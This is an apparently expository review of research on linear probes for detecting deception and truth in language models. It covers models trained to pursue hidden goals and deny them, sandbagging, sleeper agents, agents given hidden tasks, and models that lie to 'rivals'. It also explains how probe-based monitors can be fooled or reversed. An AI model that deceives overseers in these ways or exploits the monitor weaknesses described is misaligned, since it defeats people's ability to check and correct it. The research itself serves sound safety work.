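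Intention is the hardest of the five to establish. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. We could test this by checking whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, if the trading bot stopped denying the tip once it learned that its boss had already read the tip, this would suggest that the bot had been trying to influence the boss's beliefs.

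### What the training labels record

A probe learns to predict its labels, and researchers have given the label "deceptive" to several different things.

| Training examples | Examples with the "deceptive" label | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | The false facts | A false statement |
| One statement after an honest or a deceptive instruction | The statement after the deceptive instruction | An instruction to deceive |
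| Replies in role-play scenarios that invite deception | Replies that another model judges deceptive | How the reply looks to a reader |
| Replies to questions that the earlier conversation settles | Replies that contradict the conversation | Usually a lie |

No row records an intention to deceive, although researchers often use such data to look for one.

The last row describes most of the training data in *Telling FIBS*, where Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations. They label "knowing falsehoods" and deliberately leave out intentions and misleading truths. In many conversations, the user asks a second question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Each reply can be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. A probe therefore can't predict whether the second reply is a lie just by detecting a lie in the first.

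Labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example through the output of a tool.
- The model gives one answer under pressure and reliably gives another when the pressure is absent.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

The second kind of evidence assumes that the pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. Smith and colleagues found a case where this is doubtful. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, so "I am Qwen" may have been an honest answer. By contrast, when they used prompts from MASK, a set of scenarios that pressure models to lie, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the false claim.

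### Training on an instruction to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained an influential deception probe in 2025 using the data in the second row. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world.
2. Insert a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it.
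3. Do the same again, but tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person.
4. Record the activations at every token of the statement except the last five, and train a linear probe to predict which instruction came first.

Leaving out the last five tokens excludes the part of the statement that makes it true or false. The probe might be applied to the same words in both conditions, such as "The blue whale is the", with different instructions before them.

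To score a whole reply, Natarajan and colleagues average the activations over its tokens, again without the last five. Because the probe is linear, this gives the same result as averaging the tokens' scores. A short lie in a long reply can therefore have little effect on the reply's score. If 10 tokens score 5 and the other 190 score 0, the average is only 0.25.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on scenarios that included concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Its AUROC was above 0.96, which is impressive for a probe trained only on simple facts, but it also sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim confirmed in a follow-up, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.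 Levy concluded that classifiers trained on similar instructions mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

The false alarms make sense given the labels. The probe's training data contained no lies by the model, because the researchers wrote the statements. The two conditions differed only in the instruction, and in both the researchers asked the model to pretend.

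Many test scenarios also involve pretending. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it was a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. It replied with a scene that included stage directions such as "I snap to attention". MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction.

### Do these probes detect intent?

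Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT to find out which choices matter most. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7 per cent, the set of facts 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens 0.6 per cent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, forgery and concealment. Some told the model to mislead without lying, for example by sharing only part of the truth. The table shows the average AUROC on ten test datasets.

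| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| The single pair that did best on separate validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row overstates performance because the researchers used the test results to choose each probe. To check how much of the gain was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe was best on both halves in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. Some types of deception therefore seem to need different probes.

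Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. They argue that the intent stays the same when the facts change from whales to history, but differs when the instruction changes from "tell a white lie" to "conceal your sources". However, changing the instruction also changes the words in the prompt, and a probe that detected only what the model had been told to do would depend just as heavily on the instructions.

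In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model to engage in each type of deception, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 types, while random rankings would put it there for about 3. This is evidence that the probes respond to more than exact wording, but the model had again been told to deceive.

A more informative test compares lies and truthful replies given under the same pressure. One part of MASK comes close to this by pressing the model to lie about well-known facts. The original probe's AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to give truthful replies higher deception scores than lies. The best alternative reached 0.697.

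In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a damaging question about the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may detect whether the model departs from what its role requires, while the other may detect whether its statements are factually correct, neither of which is an intention to deceive.

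The activations may contain the relevant information despite the poor scores. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-play replies that GPT-4o had judged honest or deceptive, then tested it on other scenarios. The AUROC was 0.874 when the trading bot had to confirm its earlier denial, 0.706 for its first report and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on the test scenarios reached 0.87 to 0.95.

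Yoo and Skapars also split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. A probe trained on role-play using only 8 to 15 of these components did almost as well on the first report and on sandbagging as one trained on those scenarios. But Yoo and Skapars needed labelled test examples to find the right components. The components that the ordinary role-play probe relied on most did not transfer well and seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play data.

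### When the text gives the answer away

If a prompt tells a model to do badly on a test, a probe can predict the behaviour from that instruction. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measured how much probes depend on such clues by filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. For probes that detect sandbagging, biased answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38.

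On models trained to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to guessing, and 0.58 for bias. In the unfiltered tests, it was 0.89 for sandbagging and 0.74 for bias.

This is strong evidence that the original scores depended on text that an ordinary text classifier could also have used. It is weaker evidence that probes can't detect intentions, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers may do so by reflex, with no intention for a probe to find.

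Hollinsworth and colleagues report better results in a test where the text gives no clue. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes were trained on conversations about other topics. After each denial, they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the inserted answers "Yes" and "No".

In the first comparison, the probe had to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of other goals. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. In a second comparison, two models denied having the same goal but only one was lying, and AUROC was 0.995. Because the first comparison holds the model fixed and the second holds the goal fixed, neither the identity of the model nor the subject of the question is likely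 to explain both results.

### Lie detection with brain scans

Neuroscientists ran into similar problems when they tried to detect lies with fMRI. In most early experiments, researchers told participants when to lie and when to tell the truth. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (2021) points out that these participants never had to decide whether to be honest. As with the instruction pairs, the label recorded what participants had been told to do.

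The lies differed from the truths in other ways. In a typical task, people picked a card and then denied having it, so the card they lied about was also the one they remembered best. Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then scanned their brains while they looked at these and other items. Nobody had to lie, but the memorised items produced more activity in the same frontal areas that had seemed to indicate lying.

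The hidden-goal experiment could have a similar weakness, because a model may simply recognise the goal it has learned. But the researchers used the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", which should cancel any effect of familiarity that is the same for both answers.

Even if lying activates a brain area, activity there doesn't necessarily indicate lying, because other mental processes may activate the area too. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013) calls the mistake of inferring lying from such activity "reverse inference".

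Letting people choose whether to lie removes the confound of being told to lie, but others remain, such as selfishness. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned 33 people while they played two games with the same pay-offs. In each game, a player saw two ways of dividing money and sent a message to a partner who couldn't see the options. In the first game, the message was true or false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the second, it only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so a player could be selfish without lying.

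A classifier trained on the first game distinguished lies from truths with 78.8 per cent accuracy. It also distinguished selfish from generous choices in the second game with 69.7 per cent accuracy, which was not significantly lower. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from selfish but honest choices.

Lee and colleagues then removed the part of the classifier's weights that predicted selfishness in the second game:

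b′ = b − [(c·b) / (c·c)] c

Here b is the list of weights, and c lists how strongly each voxel's activity covaries with selfish choices in the second game. For example, if b is (2, 1) and c is (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1). On single decisions, the corrected classifier detected lies about as well as before (AUROC 0.560, compared with 0.566). It also distinguished lies from honest selfish choices, but only slightly better than chance (0.533). The scans therefore seem to contain some information specific to lying, but much less than the first accuracy figure suggested.

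### Can a probe read what a model believes?

A lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it believes. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, argue that researchers had not shown that probes could read beliefs. They trained truth probes on LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes generally did well on a subject left out of training. But five of the six did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would get every such statement wrong. Adding other negated statements to the training data did not solve the problem.

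More varied training might help, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they already know to be true or false. Among these, the true statements may also be the ones that are commonly believed, easy to check online or acceptable to say. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. But it could fail on questions whose answers nobody has been able to check, which are the ones for which people want a lie detector.

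Training without truth labels doesn't avoid this problem. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on pairs that each contain a statement and its negation. The two scores in each pair should add up to 1 and be far apart, as they would be if one statement were clearly true and the other clearly false. But a score for "commonly believed" could meet the same conditions. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In two of the three layers they examined, the non-linear probes had learned to detect which statement contained the negation.

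They also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. If a model were 60 per cent sure of a statement, Contrast-Consistent Search would still push the probe's score towards 0 or 1, because training rewards scores that are far apart.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that knowing what is true could help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. This is their reply to some critics, who argue that a system trained only to predict the next word has no reason to keep track of what is true. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does keep track.

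### Does deception have to match one internal variable?

Even if a model has beliefs that a probe can read, it may not have a separate variable for deception. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that calling a system deceptive describes it as an agent with beliefs and goals, while a direction in the activations is part of a description of how the system works. The two descriptions sometimes match closely, as with the direction in language models that reliably makes them refuse a request.

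But a match isn't guaranteed. We might say a chess program knows that one move is better than another because of its whole search through possible games, even though no single part of the program may represent this knowledge. Angelou and Smith compare the search for a deception variable to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. A model might deceive by combining its goals with predictions about what a user will conclude, both of which it would also use in honest conversation.

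One reader replied that beliefs about simple facts, such as the capital of France, probably do correspond to something simple. A probe could then detect when a model says the opposite of what it believes, which might be enough to catch strategic deception. One of the post's authors doubted that this would extend to beliefs such as "this safeguard is adequate". He added that a model could deceive a user without lying, by saying whatever the user wants to hear without caring whether it is true.

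The argument is a good reason not to infer a "deception variable" from a successful probe. A probe can work without one by using some combination of signals that usually accompanies deception. The same author accepted that training a probe on labelled examples might not require solving the problem he had raised. But the probe can work in new situations only if the signals it relies on also appear there. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogation, which can work because liars are often stressed, even though stress is not the same as lying.

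### Detecting deception without measuring it

A pregnancy test detects pregnancy indirectly, by measuring a hormone. Lee and colleagues note that it is very accurate in the general population but unreliable among people with certain cancers that raise the same hormone. A deception probe could similarly be useful by measuring something correlated with deception, if its developers know which harmless cases also produce high scores and how common they are.

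Anthropic reported an early example in 2024 using "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple probe predicted which prompts would set off the bad behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe is a good detector for these models even if it responds only to the trigger and the models don't intend to deceive anyone.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to practical monitoring. They gave AI agents ordinary computer tasks and, in some cases, told them to carry out a hidden task the user had not requested. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". A probe trained to recognise lies could then detect a harmful action even if the agent had not said anything false.

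On two collections of such tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976, and cost far more to run. The difference was larger when the researchers set the thresholds so that each probe or monitor flagged only 1 per cent of harmless steps. For one large model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did.

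These agents had been told to misbehave, so a probe might have detected the instruction. But the researchers counted each agent's steps as harmless until it started on its hidden task. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have raised false alarms on those early steps. Comparing steps only within episodes that had a hidden task would test more directly whether the probe was just detecting the instruction.

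A developer who wants to rely on such a probe needs further evidence. The test should include harmless cases that resemble deception, such as fiction and truthful answers under pressure, and the honest and deceptive examples should come from the same model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied a detector that used text rather than activations. It caught 89 per cent of sandbagging when the examples came from different models but only 2 per cent when they came from the same one, because it had learned to recognise the models.

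The false-alarm rate matters more when deception is rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 per cent of harmful steps and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 100,000 steps, it would flag 90 harmful steps and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Such a probe could still be useful if a second check is easy to run, but not if every alarm shuts the system down. The threshold also has to be set in advance, but Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs using the harmless steps in the test.

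Researchers should also compare the probe with simpler methods. In the hidden-goal experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had been truthful and used its probabilities of answering "Yes" or "No" as an alternative to the probe. This method's median AUROC was 0.913, slightly higher than the probe's 0.908.

Clear examples of models deceiving strategically without being told to are the hardest evidence to obtain. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough of them to test a detector properly. A probe trained on simpler cases may still detect this kind of deception, but a developer would need evidence that it does before taking a costly step, such as pausing deployment, based on the probe's score.

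A probe that works well on a model may still miss a problem if the test doesn't trigger it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials when the model gave them to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may "believe" its denial when talking to a free user. An auditor who tested it only as a free user would probably have found nothing wrong.

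## If a truth probe fails on a model that lies, has the model lost the truth?

Researchers sometimes find that a probe trained on honest answers scores well below 0.5 on a model that lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that ambiguous training labels can produce such a score. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

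In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one letter, and the user's message explains which letter means 0 and which means 1. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

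| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials will have the same weights whichever label the researcher uses. This is called aliasing. Testing the probe on new ally trials won't reveal it because the two labels agree there too. They differ only on rival trials, where the prescribed answer depends on both the bit and the user's role, just as a disc's colour in Othello depends on its owner and whose turn it is.

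### Why the two scores add up to one

Suppose the ally-trained probe gives these scores on four rival trials:

| True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe should give higher scores when the bit is 1. This probe does so in only one of the four pairs that match a 1 with a 0, so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. A probe for the prescribed answer should give higher scores in the last two rows. This probe does so in the other three pairs, so its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

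The two figures always add up to 1, because every rival trial with a true bit of 1 has a prescribed answer of 0, and vice versa:

AUROC for the prescribed answer
= P(score when the prescribed answer is 1 > score when it is 0)
= P(score when the bit is 0 > score when the bit is 1)
= 1 − AUROC for the truth

A tie counts as half a success for both the truth and the prescribed answer, so a truth probe that scored 0.006 on rival trials also scored 0.994 as a probe for the prescribed answer.

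### What the activations still contain

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. After training, it lied on every rival trial. Jayabahu then trained two kinds of probe to predict the true bit from the final layer, just before the model answered. One kind learned from ally trials only, and the other from both ally and rival trials. The table shows their AUROC on new rival trials, for this model and several others.

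| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | Ally-trained probe | Probe trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying (three runs) | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded for lying | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
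| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the ally-trained probe ranked almost every pair of rival trials backwards, but the second probe recovered the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the information was still there. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about 700 training examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not compare probes with equal amounts of data.

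The models in the last two rows had also been rewarded for lying, but they learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which is wrong about half the time. Their ally-trained probes were not reversed, so aliasing makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. The rate of lying doesn't reliably predict a reversal either. But in every recorded case where a model told allies the truth at least 98 per cent of the time and lied to rivals at least 99 per cent of the time, the ally-trained probe scored 0.056 or less at the final layer.

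The reversal happened late in the network. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe's AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. This may be because late layers mostly encode the answer the model is about to give. Jayabahu did not test whether the probe followed the answer the model actually gave or the one it was supposed to give. That test would require trials where the model makes mistakes.

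The probe results don't support the idea that rewarding a model for lying, as opposed to telling it to lie, teaches it to hide the truth. In eight comparisons where the rewarded and instructed versions of a model both followed the rules perfectly, the ally-trained probe scored 0 on both. Llama-3.1-8B, which was not part of those comparisons, did show a difference: the probe scored 0 after reward training and at least 0.985 when the model was only following an instruction. But the instructed version lied to rivals on only 73.5 per cent of trials.

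### Why a score far below 0.5 is a sign of information

If the activations contained nothing related to the bit, the probe's scores would rank rival trials at random. With about 75 test trials for each value of the bit, its AUROC would then fall between roughly 0.41 and 0.59 95% of the time. An AUROC of 0.006 is far outside this range, so the probe is clearly detecting something related to the bit, as the reversed colour probes did in Othello.

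Reversing the probe's scores everywhere wouldn't produce a good truth probe, because the reversed probe would be wrong on ally trials. The probe trained on both roles is not a reversed copy of the first. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' weights at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, while a reversed copy would give −1. Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's scores on new ally trials, so its success with both roles is unconfirmed.

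In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues told models to judge factual statements incorrectly and trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" answer that the instruction called for. The probes did well, especially in the middle layers. Since the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, reversing the probe's predictions makes it a truth probe. Its success shows that the activations distinguish true statements from false ones, but not whether the probe detects the truth or the planned answer.

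### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models often train a new probe for each one. To test how this affects the results, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. In this version of the game, the model answered with the bit itself instead of a letter. Jayabahu trained a "frozen" probe once, on ally trials with one of the wordings. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu compared this probe with a "refitted" probe trained on ally trials with that wording.

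| | Lowest AUROC on rival trials | Highest AUROC on rival trials |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probes | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| Frozen probe | 0.875 | 1.000 |

The refitted results suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth, but the frozen probe showed no reversal with any wording. The two probes differed most under the most forceful instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ally trials alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer either probe.

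Probe scores could differ widely even when the model lied about equally often. With two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals 80.3 and 80.5 per cent of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe has the same weights in every condition, so any change in its results must come from the activations. But it can fail to transfer to a new task. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on both roles in the original game to a version where the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model. Probes trained on the new version reached 1.000. It therefore helps to report results from both frozen and newly trained probes, since a low frozen score may mean only that the information has moved to another direction.

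### A bit the model has to infer

An important weakness of the main experiments is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could succeed by finding a copy of the text even if the model had done nothing with it.

Jayabahu therefore wrote prompts that only implied the bit. For example, a prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q and 0 otherwise, which makes the bit 0. Other prompts reversed the rule or swapped the quantities, so the bit depended on both the rule and the position of the larger number, combined by another XOR.

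In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals, a probe for the bit, trained on both roles, was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it perfectly by layer 4. Other probes perfectly identified the rule and the position of the larger number at layers 8 and 16, where the probe for the bit was still at chance. This suggests that the model combined the rule and the position in later layers, and it makes simple copying an unlikely explanation.

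The probe also worked on prompts about subjects it wasn't trained on. After training on two of the four prompt types, it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards. But the new prompts required the same kind of comparison, so this doesn't show that the probe would detect other inferred truths.

The inferred-bit experiment was also a weaker test of lying. In one run, the model lied to rivals on only 54.5 per cent of trials and gave allies the right answer on 73.3 per cent. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed. Nobody has yet shown in this game that a model still encodes the truth when it reliably lies about something it had to work out.

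### The better readout was the weaker lever

Jayabahu also pushed the activations of the instructed Gemma model along each probe's direction while it answered rivals in the original game. The table shows how often the model told the truth when the bit was 1, for pushes at layer 32 ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| Direction | Lowest rate of truthful answers (%) | Highest rate (%) |
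|---|---|---|
| Ally-trained probe | 16.1 | 92.9 |
| Probe trained on both roles | 36.5 | 52.4 |

At layer 32, the ally-trained direction influenced the model's answers much more than the other direction did, even though the ally-trained probe had failed to read the truth on rival trials. At layers 8 and 16, where the two directions were almost identical, their effects were similar. The ally-trained direction may include more of whatever determines the answer at layer 32, but the experiment can't establish this. When the bit was 0, the model almost always lied, whichever direction Jayabahu used. The pushes may only have made it more or less likely to answer "1".

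A researcher who chose between the two probes by how well they steered the model would therefore have picked the worse truth probe. The model must still use the true bit somewhere, because it reliably gives rivals the opposite.

### Truth and negation

Role is not the only property that can reverse a truth probe. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that truth probes often failed on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this by showing that models encode truth along two directions, one of which depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In the form that Long and colleagues give, the activation is approximately

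h = μ + τg + τp·d

where μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g is the general truth direction, and d is the one that depends on negation, called the polarity direction.

For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false lies along g + d. For negated ones, it lies along g − d. If a researcher uses g + d as the weights of a probe, the gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

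(g + d)·(g − d) = |g|² − |d|²

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if g is longer than d, and in reverse if d is longer. If g and d have the same length, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

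At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, compared with 10 per cent for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The formula predicts this pattern. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes one stage of the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

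Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates g from d, just as training on both roles separates the bit from the prescribed answer. *Truth is Universal* reports that a probe built this way was 95 per cent accurate on realistic lies, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. A reader asked whether the "general" direction might itself be a combination of other features that would fail on, say, French text. A co-author agreed that they couldn't rule this out, although the direction had worked on new topics and new types of statement.

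### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In Jayabahu's game, the lie is always the opposite of a fact. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied more varied errors. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, a model with "Bob" in its prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They created 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

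They trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The training labels were aliased here too, because the correct answer and the model's answer were the same for Alice. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the correct answer for Bob. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's wrong answer instead, much as the ally-trained probes' outputs did in the secret-bit game.

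To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between a poor probe and a good one their method recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor came from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the correct answers for Alice. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75 per cent. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

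This is encouraging because the probes weren't trained on any examples of the models' errors. However, each model still needed the correct answers for Alice, and a model that never had to answer correctly might not keep computing them.

### When a conversation reverses the probe

Training a probe on one kind of labelled falsehood can't rule out every other property that matches truth in the training data. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

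They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, the same remedy as training on both allies and rivals. They tested the new probe during a conversation in which the model appeared to promote the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to 0.

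A similar reversal happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, though the correct answers there are more open to dispute. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the probe's scores rose and fell as it switched roles. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change because it is playing a different role, not because its knowledge has changed.

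In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far context moves these directions. They asked four models to support or reject statements, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false response from the activation before the true one. In early layers, the difference with the passage was almost at right angles to the difference without it, but the two became more similar in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

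These angles may not be about truth. The true response always supports a true statement and rejects a false one, so mislabelling a statement would reverse the sign of both its differences and leave the angle between them unchanged. The experiment shows that context changes how the model represents a choice between two responses, but the angles would be the same with random truth labels.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a more general representation. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type of statement (facts, logic, definitions, fiction or ethics) worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. So there was a direction that worked for every type, but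 training on a single type had not found it.

That direction may not represent truth alone. In one of the datasets, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. A probe that detected only whether statements were true would have classified this dataset backwards. The general direction also worked poorly for steering the model, as in Jayabahu's game. Pushing along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing along directions for particular types increased that preference.

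### Monitoring without labelled lies

A developer who has never caught a model lying can't calculate a truth probe's AUROC on its lies, so they can't see that the probe is reversed. This could be serious if the monitor compares the probe's reading with the model's answer. Suppose the bit is 1 and the model tells a rival that it is 0. An ally-trained probe that follows the prescribed answer also reads 0, so the monitor finds no conflict and passes the lie as honest.

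Without labelled lies, good results on trusted answers show only that the probe detects something that correlates with truth when the model is honest. Its readings in a new situation can't prove that the model is honest or that it is lying. The developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing the probe where the model has a harmless reason to say something false, such as a game or an opposite-day prompt. A probe whose readings reverse in these tests is unsafe to use, but a probe that passes may still fail elsewhere, as the chakra conversation shows.

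The choice of layer may also help. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance is at least 95 per cent of the best at any layer. A developer can find this layer using trusted answers alone, and it avoids the late layers, where probes followed Bob's mistakes. But in the experiment by Poulis and colleagues, probes at layer 4 were already nearly perfect on affirmative statements while reversing on negated ones, so the same rule could lead a developer to choose a layer that is too early.

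Another approach is to look for unusual activations without deciding what is true. Mallen and colleagues collected the scores of probes at every layer into a list, x, for each question. Using only Alice's easy questions, they calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, then measured how unusual each new list was:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

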